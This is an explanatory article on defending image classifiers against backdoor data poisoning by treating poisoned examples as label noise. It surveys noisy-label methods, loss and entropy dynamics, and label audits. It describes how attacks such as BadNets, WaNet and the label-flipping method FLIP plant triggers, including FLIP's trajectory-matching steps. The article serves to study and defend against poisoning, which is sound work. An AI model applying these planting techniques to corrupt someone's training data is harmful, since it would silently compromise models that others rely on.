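# Using noisy-label learning methods to defend against backdoor poisoning

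## Backdoor poisoning seen as label noise

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs, such as photographs or text, into a fixed set of classes. It learns from a training set, a large collection of examples, each labelled with its class. Most organisations get some of these labels from anonymous paid workers on crowdsourcing platforms, captions on the web or datasets compiled by strangers, so they train on labels whose accuracy they cannot guarantee.

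Label noise means training labels that differ from the true class, whether by accident or by design. Research on label noise is older than research on backdoor poisoning, and it looks for ways to train an accurate classifier despite the wrong labels. Backdoor poisoning is an attack in which someone tampers with a small part of the training set so that the trained model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but outputs a class of the attacker's choice (the target class) whenever the input contains a particular pattern (the trigger). The trigger might be a sticker in the corner of a photograph or an odd phrase in a text.

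Noisy-label learning is relevant to backdoor poisoning because the tampered examples often have wrong labels. An attacker who wants a model to classify every photograph with the sticker as a bird can add the sticker to pictures of trucks and dogs and label them "bird". A training method that finds or ignores wrong labels should also find or ignore these. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reviews 62 such methods. Liu and colleagues were the first to test directly whether methods of this kind defend against backdoor poisoning. How well we should expect them to work depends on what kind of label noise a backdoor attack produces.

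### Kinds of label noise

Let $y$ be an example's true class and $\tilde{y}$ its label in the training set. Researchers usually describe label noise with a transition matrix $T$, whose entry $T_{ij} = p(\tilde{y}=j \mid y=i)$ is the probability that an example of class $i$ has label $j$. If every label is correct, $T$ is the identity matrix.

Symmetric noise spreads the errors evenly. With $c$ classes and a noise rate $\tau$, an example keeps its true label with probability $1-\tau$ and receives each of the other labels with probability $\tau/(c-1)$. Asymmetric noise favours particular mistakes. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) gives the flips that researchers commonly impose on it, among them bird to airplane, truck to automobile, and cat and dog for each other. Here is what the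 two kinds look like for three classes, with a noise rate of 20% (in the asymmetric case, for cats and dogs only):

| True class | Symmetric: cat | dog | truck | Asymmetric: cat | dog | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| dog | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| truck | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In both halves of the table, the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. In instance-dependent noise, it also depends on the input $x$, so the probability becomes $p(\tilde{y}=j \mid y=i, x)$. For example, a blurred photo of a cat can be more likely to have a wrong label than a sharp one. *Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023) treats this as the general case, with asymmetric noise as a simpler version and symmetric noise as a simpler version still.

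Human labeling mistakes are instance-dependent. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) had three paid workers label each CIFAR-10 training image. A single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time. Majority voting lowered the error rate to 9.03%, and choosing a wrong label whenever any of the three workers had given one raised it to 40.21%. Workers mostly confused classes that look alike, and they mixed up trucks and automobiles far more often than most other pairs.

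### How a backdoor enters the data

Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) give a definition in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* that covers most of the attacks in the literature. Let $G$ be a function that adds the trigger to an input and let $t$ be the target class. The attacker picks some training pairs $(x, y)$ and replaces each with $(G(x), t)$. The poisoning rate is the fraction of training examples altered. If the attack works, the trained model $f$ satisfies $f(x) = y$ for ordinary inputs but $f(G(x)) = t$ for triggered ones.

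In a dirty-label attack, the altered examples come from other classes, so the label $t$ is false. Three such attacks recur throughout the defence literature, and they differ only in $G$.

- **BadNets.** Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, paste a small fixed pattern onto the image. In one demonstration they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and their model classified it as a speed-limit sign.
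- **Blend.** Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mix a pattern $p$ faintly into the picture, so that $G(x) = (1-\lambda)x + \lambda p$ for some small $\lambda$.
- **WaNet.** Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bend the image very slightly with one fixed, smooth warp. People asked to tell altered images from genuine ones were wrong 28% of the time with WaNet, against at most 7.7% with four earlier attacks.

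In WaNet, Nguyen and Tran also give some training images a random warp and leave their labels correct, which teaches the model to respond only to the one chosen warp. Some altered images in such a training set are therefore correctly labelled.

A clean-label attack alters only examples that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. Simply stamping the trigger on some pictures of birds mostly fails, because the model can recognise a bird by its ordinary features and has little need to use the trigger. When Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tested this in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, only one target class passed 50% attack success, even at 25% poisoning. Their label-consistent attack therefore makes the pictures harder to classify before adding the trigger, either with small perturbations that raise another classifier's loss or by using a generative model to shift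 the picture part of the way towards a different class. A person still sees a bird, but the model can now learn the trigger more easily than the bird's features.

In a label-only attack, the attacker changes labels but not inputs. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) considers the case where crowd workers collude to do this. Its method, FLIP, chooses the labels so that training on them imitates training on a conventionally poisoned dataset. Changing 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels made the trigger work 99.4% of the time.

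### The analogy, stated exactly

A dirty-label attack fits the notation for instance-dependent noise without any strain. Take $x$ to be the input as it appears in the training set, and assume that the trigger never occurs there naturally. Then

$$p(\tilde{y}=t \mid y, x) = 1 \ \text{ if } x \text{ contains the trigger}, \qquad p(\tilde{y}=y \mid y, x) = 1 \ \text{ otherwise}.$$

A dirty-label poison is a mislabelled example, and the trigger completely determines whether the label is wrong and which false label the example gets. The true class does not affect the false label, and neither does chance once the attacker has picked which examples to alter.

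One can still average over the images and write down a transition matrix for the attack. Suppose the attacker poisons 5% of CIFAR-10, or 2,500 images, drawn evenly from the nine non-target classes. Each of those classes loses about 5.6% of its images to the target class, and there are no other errors, so the matrix looks like mild asymmetric noise. But averaging leaves out that all 2,500 mislabeled images share a pattern, and that they make up a third of the 7,500 images labeled as the target class.

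Label noise rates are also typically much higher than poisoning rates. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) reports results for symmetric noise at rates from 20% to 80%, and Song and colleagues cite estimates of 8.0% to 38.5% for real datasets. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that the most common poisoning rates were 1% and 5%.

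| | Random (symmetric) noise | Dirty-label poison |
|---|---|---|
| Feature shared by the mislabelled inputs | None | The trigger |
| Wrong label | Any other class | Always the target class |
| Typical rate in experiments | 20% to 80% | 1% to 5% |
| What selects the examples | Chance | The attacker |

The shared feature probably matters most, because it lets a network fit every poisoned example with a single rule, "sticker means bird". No rule predicts random errors, so a network can fit them only by memorising them one at a time. This difference affects when the network learns the poisoned examples. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that networks learn strong backdoors before the ordinary task and weak ones after it.

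There is nevertheless good evidence that dirty-label poisons look like ordinary labelling errors to a model trained without the trigger. To such a model, a truck with a trigger sticker and the label "bird" would resemble any other mislabelled truck. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 examples known to be unpoisoned, then used it to score a training set of 50,000 in which 100 were poisoned. The poisoned examples tended to have high loss, meaning that the classifier assigned their labels low probability. About 20 of the roughly 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, whereas 300 images chosen at random would include fewer than one on average.

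Huang and colleagues similarly found that, inside a network trained in the ordinary way on poisoned data, the poisoned images form their own cluster. If the network instead learns its internal features from the images without labels, the poisoned images lie near others of their true class. They liken the remaining step, fitting a simple classifier on those features, to learning with noisy labels. The analogy therefore seems to hold best for a model that has not yet learned from the poisoned dataset's labels.

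It does not cover the other attack types equally well. A clean-label attack contains no wrong labels for a defence to find. The table describes label-only attacks poorly, even though they consist entirely of wrong labels, because the training images do not contain the trigger and the wrong label need not always be the same. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, examined 1,500 FLIP label changes meant to make triggered trucks count as deer. Of these, 1,297 were on trucks and 1,209 used the label "deer", so a defence that looked for one source class and one false label would miss some of them.

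### Why accuracy does not reveal a backdoor

Researchers on noisy labels judge a method by its clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f(x) = y].$$

This is a sensible choice for them, because lost accuracy is the damage that noise does. Backdoor researchers need a second measure, the attack success rate. In the version that Turner and colleagues use, it is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class:

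$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr[f(G(x)) = t \mid y \neq t].$$

A competent attacker leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged. Gu and colleagues planted 90 backdoors in a classifier of handwritten digits, one for each pair of source and target digits, and the error on clean images never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points. They concluded that validation testing alone could not detect the attack. Nguyen and Tran's CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 94.15% and an attack success rate of 99.55%. FLIP lowered clean accuracy slightly more, by 1.8 points in Jha and colleagues' experiment, but a practitioner with no unpoisoned model for comparison would hardly notice the drop.

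A high score in a noisy-label paper is therefore not evidence for or against a method's resistance to backdoors, because the method could reach the same clean accuracy by discarding every poisoned example or by learning from all of them. Backdoor papers often have the opposite problem of omitting clean accuracy, which is nearly as unhelpful because a defence can always lower attack success by ruining the model. Abad and colleagues found that about 65% of the defence papers at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences reported an attack success rate, but only about 48% and 39% reported clean accuracy.

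Published attack success rates also need careful reading because definitions vary. The formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts every test input, including those that truly belong to the target class. With ten classes of equal size, a flawless model with no backdoor would score 10%. Dey and Islam count only images from the one class under attack, and they point out that the baseline is above zero even then. A model trained on correct labels classified 6.1% of triggered dog images as "cat" through ordinary confusion, but only 0.1% of triggered truck images as "deer".

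### What the defender controls and knows

The defender is a practitioner who has received a training set from outside and will train a classifier on it. The attacker can change only the data. Gu and colleagues and Nguyen and Tran originally imagined a dishonest party who trains the model and hands it over, but their triggers can also enter through the data alone, and Huang and colleagues classify both as attacks through the data. The defender chooses the model, loss function and training schedule, and can also drop examples or change their labels. Noisy-label methods are designed for this setting. Most backdoor research has focused elsewhere. By Abad and colleagues' count, nearly 60% of defences act on a model after training, 33% act during training, and fewer than 5% act before it.

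The defender does not know the trigger, the target class or the poisoning rate, and may have no sign that anyone has attacked the data. Methods differ in whether the defender also has a trusted set, a small collection of examples known to be unaltered and correctly labelled. Turner and colleagues' check with 1,024 examples requires one, but the methods of Huang and colleagues and of Dey and Islam do not. Abad and colleagues call access to clean training data unrealistic in many real settings, although a clean holdout set for measurement is a standard assumption in the field.

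Not knowing the poisoning rate is a particular problem for noisy-label methods used against backdoors. Song and colleagues note that many of these methods use an estimate of the noise rate to decide how many examples to keep, and in real data that estimate would include both honest mistakes and planted ones. If a dataset had the 9% error rate that Wei and colleagues measured after majority voting, plus 1% poison, a method could remove nine out of every ten wrong labels, a very good result for a noisy-label method, and still leave every poisoned example in place. An attacker may also need less than 1%. Chen and colleagues exceeded 90% attack success on face recognition by adding around 50 poisoned examples to a training set of about 600,000.

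## Which training examples a network learns first

Most noisy-label methods separate wrong labels from right ones by when the network learns them. A network tends to learn patterns that many training examples share before it memorises labels that contradict those patterns, so for a while the wrong labels are easy to detect. Poisoned examples are often not easy to detect this way, because they all share the trigger, and the network can learn that pattern early too.

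Early in training, wrongly labelled examples tend to have a higher loss than most correctly labelled ones. The usual training loss for a classifier, cross-entropy, is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the example's label. An untrained network with ten classes gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so its loss is about 2.3 on every example. After a few epochs (passes through the training set), it might give "truck" a probability of 0.9 for a typical picture of a truck. If the picture is labelled "truck", the loss is 0.1. If it is labelled "bird" and the network gives "bird" a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Small-loss selection trains only on the examples with the lowest loss, on the assumption that their labels are right. It also discards some hard clean examples, which are correctly labelled but slow for the network to fit.

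### Shared patterns first, individual labels later

Much of the evidence for this order goes back to *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* by Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), who compared networks trained on real data with networks trained on random labels or on random noise in place of images. In one experiment, they trained a small network for one epoch from 100 different starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, which suggests that the easy ones follow simple patterns that it reliably finds in the first epoch. With random noise as input, the error rates of different examples varied no more than expected by chance. Enlarging the dataset also lengthened training much more when it contained noise, because a new real image mostly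 shares patterns with earlier ones, while the network has to memorise each additional random example.

Li and colleagues observed the same pattern with wrong labels in their work on Dynamics-Aware Loss. They trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, with instance-dependent wrong labels on 40% of the images. Accuracy on the correctly labelled images rose quickly from the start. Accuracy on the mislabelled images, measured against their wrong labels, rose slowly for several epochs and then quickly. With cross-entropy, the network eventually fitted 100% of both groups, so the loss can be used to separate the groups only for a limited time.

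The usual explanation concerns gradients, which determine how each example changes the network's weights. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) says that the gradients of noisy examples are inconsistent and may cancel out early in training, whereas those from the shared patterns of a class agree and add up. By the same reasoning, the gradients from a dirty-label backdoor should also add up, because its examples consistently pair the trigger with the attacker's chosen label.

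### A worked example

Take 50,000 images in ten equal classes, and consider a single feature that is either present in an image ($s_i = 1$) or absent ($s_i = 0$). Let $w$ be the weight through which this feature raises the network's score for class $t$. With cross-entropy, the first training steps change $w$ in proportion to

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\left(\mathbb{1}[\tilde{y}_i = t] - p_t(x_i)\right),$$

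where $p_t(x_i)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $t$ and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the label is $t$ and 0 otherwise. At the start $p_t$ is about 0.1 for every image. An image with the feature and the label $t$ therefore contributes 0.9, one with the feature and another label contributes −0.1, and one without the feature contributes nothing.

Suppose that the attacker has poisoned 5% of the 50,000 training images. All 2,500 poisoned images contain the trigger and have the label $t$, so the average push from the trigger towards the target class is $0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.045$. The network can fit the label of a single randomly mislabelled image only through some feature specific to that image. The push on that feature is $0.9/50{,}000 = 0.000018$, which is 2,500 times smaller.

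The features that an image shares with its true class make a random wrong label even harder to learn. With 20% symmetric noise, 80% of trucks have the label "truck" and about 2.2% have the label "bird". A feature found in all trucks and no other images gets a push of $0.1 \times (0.8 - 0.1) = 0.07$ towards "truck" and $0.1 \times (0.022 - 0.1) \approx -0.008$ towards "bird". The loss on a truck labelled "bird" therefore rises at first. The same features push a poisoned truck towards "truck", but its trigger also pushes it towards "bird".

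It is less clear whether the network learns the trigger before the ordinary task. A feature present in every bird and nothing else would get a push of $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, twice the trigger's at 5% poison, but real photographs seldom contain such a feature. A feature found in 60% of birds and 20% of everything else gets $0.06 \times 0.9 - 0.18 \times 0.1 = 0.036$, slightly less than the trigger. If the attacker poisons only 0.2% of the data, or 100 images, the trigger's push falls to $0.002 \times 0.9 = 0.0018$.

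| Feature | Images that have it | Initial push towards its class |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect bird feature | 5,000 | 0.09 |
| Trigger, 5% poison | 2,500 | 0.045 |
| Imperfect bird feature | 12,000 | 0.036 |
| Trigger, 0.2% poison | 100 | 0.0018 |
| Peculiarity of one mislabelled image | 1 | 0.000018 |

The poisoning rate alone can change the order in which a network learns. At 5%, the network learns the trigger at about the same time as the main features of the ordinary task. At 0.2%, it learns the trigger well after those features, but still a factor of 100 ahead of any single random labeling mistake.

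A network should also learn a faint overlay or a slight warp more slowly than a bright sticker. If it registers the trigger with strength $a$ instead of 1, the gradient on the weight and the weight's effect on the class score are both multiplied by $a$. The score then rises at a rate proportional to $a^2$, so a trigger that registers half as strongly takes about four times as long to learn.

The example is much simpler than real training. A real network has to learn to detect the trigger before it can give that detector a weight, and it can use many peculiarities of a mislabelled image together. The figures are therefore a guide to the order of learning, but they cannot predict the epoch in which a network will learn a given example.

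### Measured loss curves

Experiments show the order that the example predicts for high poisoning rates. The standard measurements come from *Anti-Backdoor Learning* by Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), a different group from the one behind Dynamics-Aware Loss. For each of nine attacks, they poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, trained a small convolutional network in the ordinary way, and plotted the average loss on poisoned and on clean images after each epoch. The attacks included BadNets, Blend, Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack, and three that plant the backdoor through the network's internal features.

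For all nine attacks, the loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean images during the first few epochs. For six of them, it was almost zero after two epochs. The exceptions were SIG, which overlays a wave pattern on images of the target class, and two of the feature-based attacks, feature collision and the latent backdoor attack. The label-consistent attack was among the six even though all its labels are correct, so fast learning comes from the trigger's link with a class and does not require a false label.

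Li and colleagues concluded that the stronger the attack, the faster the loss on its poisoned images falls. The three slow attacks did have the lowest success rates, at 88.5% for feature collision, 99.1% for the latent backdoor attack and 99.5% for SIG. But eight of the nine attacks scored above 99%, so apart from feature collision, their success rates differed by less than one percentage point. The poisoning rate had a clearer effect. When Li and colleagues ran BadNets at 1%, 5% and 10%, the loss on poisoned images fell faster at each higher rate, as expected from the worked example.

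They argue that this must happen because a trigger has to be easy to learn, or the attack would fail or need far more poisoned data. That is only partly right. In their own tests at different poisoning rates, four of six attacks succeeded almost every time with just 0.5% of the data poisoned. A trigger only has to be learnable by the end of training, not within the first two epochs.

"Anti-Backdoor Learning" also warns against relying on average loss, because some poisoned images keep a high loss while the average falls. A few attacks can succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned examples, so the images that keep a high loss may be enough to plant a backdoor. Later in training, the loss on clean images falls too. After 20 epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned by BadNets, only 26% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss contained the trigger, though a random draw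 would be expected to give 10%. The paper's defence, also called Anti-Backdoor Learning, therefore changes the training loss to keep the two groups apart.

### The same pattern in entropy

A more recent measurement avoids the labels altogether. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, followed the entropy of the network's predictions,

$$H(x) = -\sum_{c} p_c(x)\log p_c(x),$$

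which is zero when the network puts all its probability on one class and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. They poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 with Blend and rescaled the entropies to run from 0 to 1 in each epoch. The entropy of the poisoned images dropped rapidly, while that of the clean images stayed higher. Towards the end of training the gap shrank considerably, because by then the network was confident about nearly everything. They therefore add up each image's entropy over many epochs before selecting which images to keep.

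They also found cases where the gap was small from the start. The network learned WaNet's slight warp more slowly than stronger triggers, and it learned triggers more slowly when the poisoning rate was lower. In another test, they gave each poisoned image a trigger picked at random from four attacks, so each trigger appeared in about a quarter of the poisoned images. The network learned these images more slowly than with Blend alone, but the four triggers still succeeded between 76% and nearly 100% of the time without a defence.

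Zhao and Wressnegger tested the role of consistency most directly by giving 10%, 30% or 50% of the poisoned images random labels. If a fraction $r$ of the poisoned images get a label drawn evenly from the ten classes, the trigger's initial push in the worked example shrinks from 0.045 to $0.045(1-r)$. As the fraction rose, the poisoned images converged more slowly, and their average entropy was often above that of the clean images during the first 30 epochs. Some of this entropy is unavoidable, since no network can be certain about an image whose trigger predicts the label only half the time. The random labels also weakened the attack, and Blend's success rate without any defence fell from 95% with 10% random labels to 65% with 50%.

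### Strong and weak backdoors

Dynamics-Aware Loss appears to take the opposite view. Li and colleagues planted triggers in 100 training images, 0.2% of the total, and argued that the network first learns patterns shared by most of the data and only later memorises the link between trigger and target class. Their evidence is indirect, because they did not plot when the network learned the trigger. They found that their loss, which becomes less responsive to poorly fitted examples as training goes on, prevented most of the backdoors that formed under cross-entropy.

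The two accounts are probably both right about their own experiments. In both, the network learns common patterns first, but the trigger is among the most common patterns in the *Anti-Backdoor Learning* dataset and rare in the other. The loss curves in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* come from a dataset with 10% poison. At that rate, the initial push in the worked example would be 0.09, which is 50 times the 0.0018 for 100 images.

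A backdoor is strong if the network learns it faster than the ordinary task, and weak otherwise. Whether it is strong depends on the combination of trigger, poisoning rate, dataset and network. BadNets is strong on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate, but the same trigger could be weak at 0.2%, or on a dataset whose classes are so easy to tell apart that the network learns them before it learns the trigger.

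A network learns a "weak" backdoor slowly, but the attack can still succeed. In Zhao and Wressnegger's experiments on CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, every attack, including WaNet, had a success rate of at least 95% against undefended networks. Weak backdoors are in some ways easier for a noisy-label defence to handle, because their examples have a high loss early in training, like ordinary mislabelled images, so small-loss selection may leave them out. With a strong backdoor, small-loss selection keeps the poisoned images as the most trustworthy in the dataset and discards hard clean examples instead. An attacker who raises the poisoning rate can therefore cause the defence to increase the proportion of poisoned images in the selected data rather than filter them out.

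A defence that removes the fastest-learned examples misses poisoned examples that the network learns slowly. A defender who does not know the poisoning rate or the trigger cannot tell in advance whether to remove the fastest-learned or the slowest-learned examples.

### What no method can tell from the data alone

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nothing sets poisoned data apart from clean data unless the defender assumes something about the clean data or the attack. A trigger is one more feature that the network can use to predict a class.

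They support this with examples more than with a formal proof. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels alone. The trained model was then more likely to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. A cat in a hat is an unusual but believable photograph with a correct label, so it is hard to say why a detector should reject it. In another example, adding a tennis ball to a picture was enough to make an ordinary ImageNet model, trained on data nobody had tampered with, answer "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that such natural counterparts exist for most kinds of planted backdoor, including in models downloaded from the internet that had been trained without poison.

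Every defence must therefore bet on some assumption. For small-loss selection, the bet is that the network fits bad examples late. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, and they define strength precisely. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be how well a model classifies, on average, unseen examples with feature $\phi$ when its training set includes exactly $k$ examples with that feature. The strength of the feature at $k$ is

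$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k),$$

the benefit of one more example. Since a model trained without poison should not obey the trigger and one trained on all the poison should, $g_\phi$ has to rise steeply somewhere in between.

To measure the strength of a backdoor trigger, researchers put a small red square on 1% of CIFAR-10 images, relabelled those images, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. The more poisoned images a model was trained on, the better it fitted the other poisoned images, while its results on clean images did not change. In seven of eight attack settings, the estimated strength ranked poisoned images above clean ones at least 97% of the time.

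The exception was a dirty-label attack at 5% poison, where the ranking was right only 61% of the time. Half the dataset still contained enough poisoned images for each model to learn the trigger fully, so one more example made no difference. Training on random 30% subsets raised the figure to 99%. A powerful backdoor can therefore look weak when measured after the network has finished learning it. Loss and entropy curves stop being informative late in training for the same reason.

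A second line of theory concerns when a backdoor can exist at all. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) study problems with two classes and a learner that picks any classifier with the fewest training errors. A problem's memorisation capacity is the largest number of separate sets of inputs, all outside the normal data, that the learner's family of classifiers can label in any combination while still agreeing with the true classifier on ordinary inputs. In their setting, the relevant sets are those that a trigger can produce, and a successful backdoor attack exists exactly when the capacity is above zero. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates these theorems and adds that a capacity of at least $k$ allows $k$ attacks at once, each with its own trigger.

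For example, suppose a linear classifier takes inputs with $d$ dimensions, but the real data vary along only some of them. The attacker chooses a direction $\eta$ at right angles to all the real data and adds it to each poisoned input. If the true classifier is $\text{sign}(\langle w^*, x\rangle)$, the learner can instead use $\text{sign}(\langle w^* + c\,\eta, x\rangle)$. On ordinary inputs $\langle \eta, x\rangle = 0$, so the prediction does not change. On a triggered input the extra term is $c\lVert\eta\rVert^2$, and a large enough $c$ of the right sign always produces the target class. With enough unused dimensions, a random direction works, so the attacker does not need to know what the real data look like.

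The number of poisoned examples that guarantees success in this construction depends on the complexity of the classifier family and on how reliable the attacker wants the trigger to be, but not on the number of clean examples. Adding clean data can therefore make the poisoning rate arbitrarily small without stopping the attack. Taken with the worked example, this means that, roughly, the number of poisoned examples determines whether the network eventually learns the trigger, and their share of the data determines when. That fits the earlier finding by Chen and colleagues that about 50 poisoned examples among 600,000 were enough.

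The theory does not rule out defence. Manoj and Blum describe a case in which a trigger can change inputs only slightly and the learner limits the size of its weights. A training set with enough poisoned examples then becomes impossible to fit perfectly, which reveals the attack. But this assumes that the clean data have no errors, and ordinary labelling mistakes could also make a dataset impossible to fit perfectly without any attack. Their main theorems concern a learner that fits everything it can, and they do not consider the order in which it does so. Methods that stop early or select examples during training rely on that order, so the theorems neither guarantee nor rule out their success.

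### Plotting the loss of each example

A practitioner can look at the order of learning in their own dataset before choosing a defence. The procedure costs little more than the first part of an ordinary training run:

1. Train the intended network with plain cross-entropy for about 20 epochs, without random crops, flips or other augmentation. Li and colleagues left augmentation out of their *Anti-Backdoor Learning* attacks because it hinders the backdoor effect.
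2. After every epoch, freeze the network and record the loss and the entropy of each training example.
3. Repeat with a few random starting points, since results from a single epoch of a single run are unstable.
4. For each label separately, plot the distribution of losses at every epoch, along with a sample of individual curves.

The last step matters because a defender doesn't know which images are poisoned, and so cannot reproduce the published plots, which average over only those images. If 5% of the dataset were poisoned, an average over the whole dataset would hide those images almost completely. But those 2,500 images would make up a third of the target class, where a strong backdoor should appear as a separate group of examples whose loss drops sharply in the first epoch or two. If only 0.2% of the dataset were poisoned, the poisoned images would make up about 2% of the class, and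 the network would probably also learn them later.

| Shape of the loss curve | What could produce it | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero within about two epochs | Strong backdoor, easy clean images, duplicates, or a natural shortcut such as a watermark | That anyone tampered with the data |
| Steady fall along with most of the class | Ordinary clean images, or a backdoor learned at the same pace | That the examples are safe |
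| High at first, then a late fall | Honest labelling errors, hard clean examples, or a weak backdoor | Whether a wrong label is accidental or planted |

An early collapse is worth following up when it is concentrated in one class and the examples look otherwise unrelated. The next step is to inspect those examples for a common pattern, such as a mark in the same corner or the same odd phrase. Comparisons between classes need care because some classes are easier to learn even without poison. Zhao and Wressnegger note this for two of CIFAR-10's ten classes, and Arpit and colleagues found many examples in clean data that a network almost always classifies correctly after one epoch.

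Among the examples a network learns late, entropy helps separate wrong labels from hard clean examples. High loss with low entropy means the network assigns most of the probability to a class other than the label, which suggests the label is wrong. If both are high, the probability is spread across several classes, and the example is more likely to be clean but hard. Neither pattern shows whether an attacker tampered with the example.

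To test whether the plot would reveal a backdoor, one can copy the dataset, add a visible trigger to a known 1% of the images, randomly relabel another 1%, and plot those two groups separately. If the planted trigger does not stand out, the plot would probably miss a real one of similar strength. If it does stand out and the original data show nothing comparable, a similar backdoor at that rate is unlikely, but the data could still contain a fainter trigger or less poison.

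## Auditing labels before training

A label audit gives every label a suspicion score before the final training run. The practitioner then deletes the highest-scoring examples and trains on the rest. An audit can avoid relying on a network that is learning the suspect labels, as a loss plot does.

Audits should work best against label-only attacks. These attacks use genuine inputs with wrong labels, so an audit that found every wrong label would remove the whole attack. However, the attacker does not choose the labels at random, and the choice affects how easy the wrong ones are to find.

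### How FLIP chooses its labels

Suppose the attacker wants a network to classify trucks as deer whenever a faint wave pattern covers the image, but cannot put the pattern into any training image. FLIP looks for labels on ordinary images that move the network's weights in the direction that triggered images would have moved them. Jha and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. The attacker trains "expert" networks on a conventionally poisoned copy of the dataset, in which every truck appears a second time with the trigger and the label "deer", and saves their weights at intervals. The victim never receives these networks or images.
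2. From saved weights $\theta_k$, the attacker takes one training step on a batch that includes triggered images and arrives at $\theta_{k+1}$. A second step from the same $\theta_k$ uses the clean versions of those images with adjustable labels, and arrives at $\phi_{k+1}$. The adjustable labels are soft, meaning that they spread probability over several classes. The attacker tunes them to minimise

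$$\frac{\lVert\theta_{k+1}-\phi_{k+1}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k\rVert^2},$$

   where the denominator stops the large early steps from dominating. This is trajectory matching.
3. The victim expects one class per image, so the attacker has to round the soft labels. For each image, the attacker takes the score of the most favoured wrong class minus that of the true class, and flips the labels of the $m$ images where this difference is largest.

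When FLIP flipped 1,500 labels, or 3% of CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 99.8% of the time on a small network called ResNet-32, and clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 89.9%. Dey and Islam repeated the attack and measured a success rate of 99.7%. The success rate depends heavily on which images are relabelled. When Jha and colleagues relabelled 1,500 randomly chosen images of the source class instead, the trigger worked only 23% of the time. The success rate also fell when FLIP flipped fewer labels, to 54.9% with 300 flips and 12.4% with 150.

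The attack is weaker against some other networks. With 1,500 flips it reached 69.5% on VGG-19, a much larger network, and 40% when the victim trained only the last layer of a large pretrained model. The attack also needs access to the training data, and an attacker who knew only 20% of the images reached 21.8%.

### Four ways to score a label

The simplest score is the loss of the assigned label, $-\log p(\tilde{y}_i \mid x_i)$, under a network trained on the dataset. Small-loss selection uses the same quantity during training.

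Two other scores use features, the list of numbers that a network computes for an image before it picks a class. Let $f_i$ be the features of image $i$, scaled to length 1, so that the inner product $\langle f_i, f_j\rangle$ measures how similar two images are. The neighbour audit takes the $k$ most similar images, $\mathcal{N}_k(i)$, and computes the share whose labels differ from that of image $i$:

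$$d(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}_k(i)} \mathbb{1}[\tilde{y}_j \neq \tilde{y}_i].$$

Zhu, Dong and Liu (2021) developed a method of this kind for ordinary label noise in *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict*. They point out that a network trained on wrong labels can memorise them and then treat them as correct, and that using features from another source avoids this. Their method assumes that similar images mostly share a true class. It also assumes that the labels of neighbouring images are independent observations with the same error rates, a condition an attacker has no reason to satisfy.

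The prototype audit compares an image with the average of each class. If $\mu_c$ is the mean of the features of all images labelled $c$, rescaled to length 1, the score is

$$p(i) = \max_{c}\,\big\langle f_i,\ \mu_c - \mu_{\tilde{y}_i}\big\rangle.$$

This is the image's similarity to the best-matching average minus its similarity to the average for its own label. It is zero when the image's own label matches best and positive when another class does. The flips contaminate these averages. In the truck-to-deer attack, about a fifth of the images labelled "deer" are flips, which pull the deer average towards trucks. Dey and Islam therefore also use a trimmed version, which drops the 20% of images in each class furthest from a provisional average and then recomputes the average.

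The example below applies both scores to a truck image with a flipped label, the same image with its correct label, and a dog image relabelled "cat". The similarities are invented for illustration, and $k = 20$.

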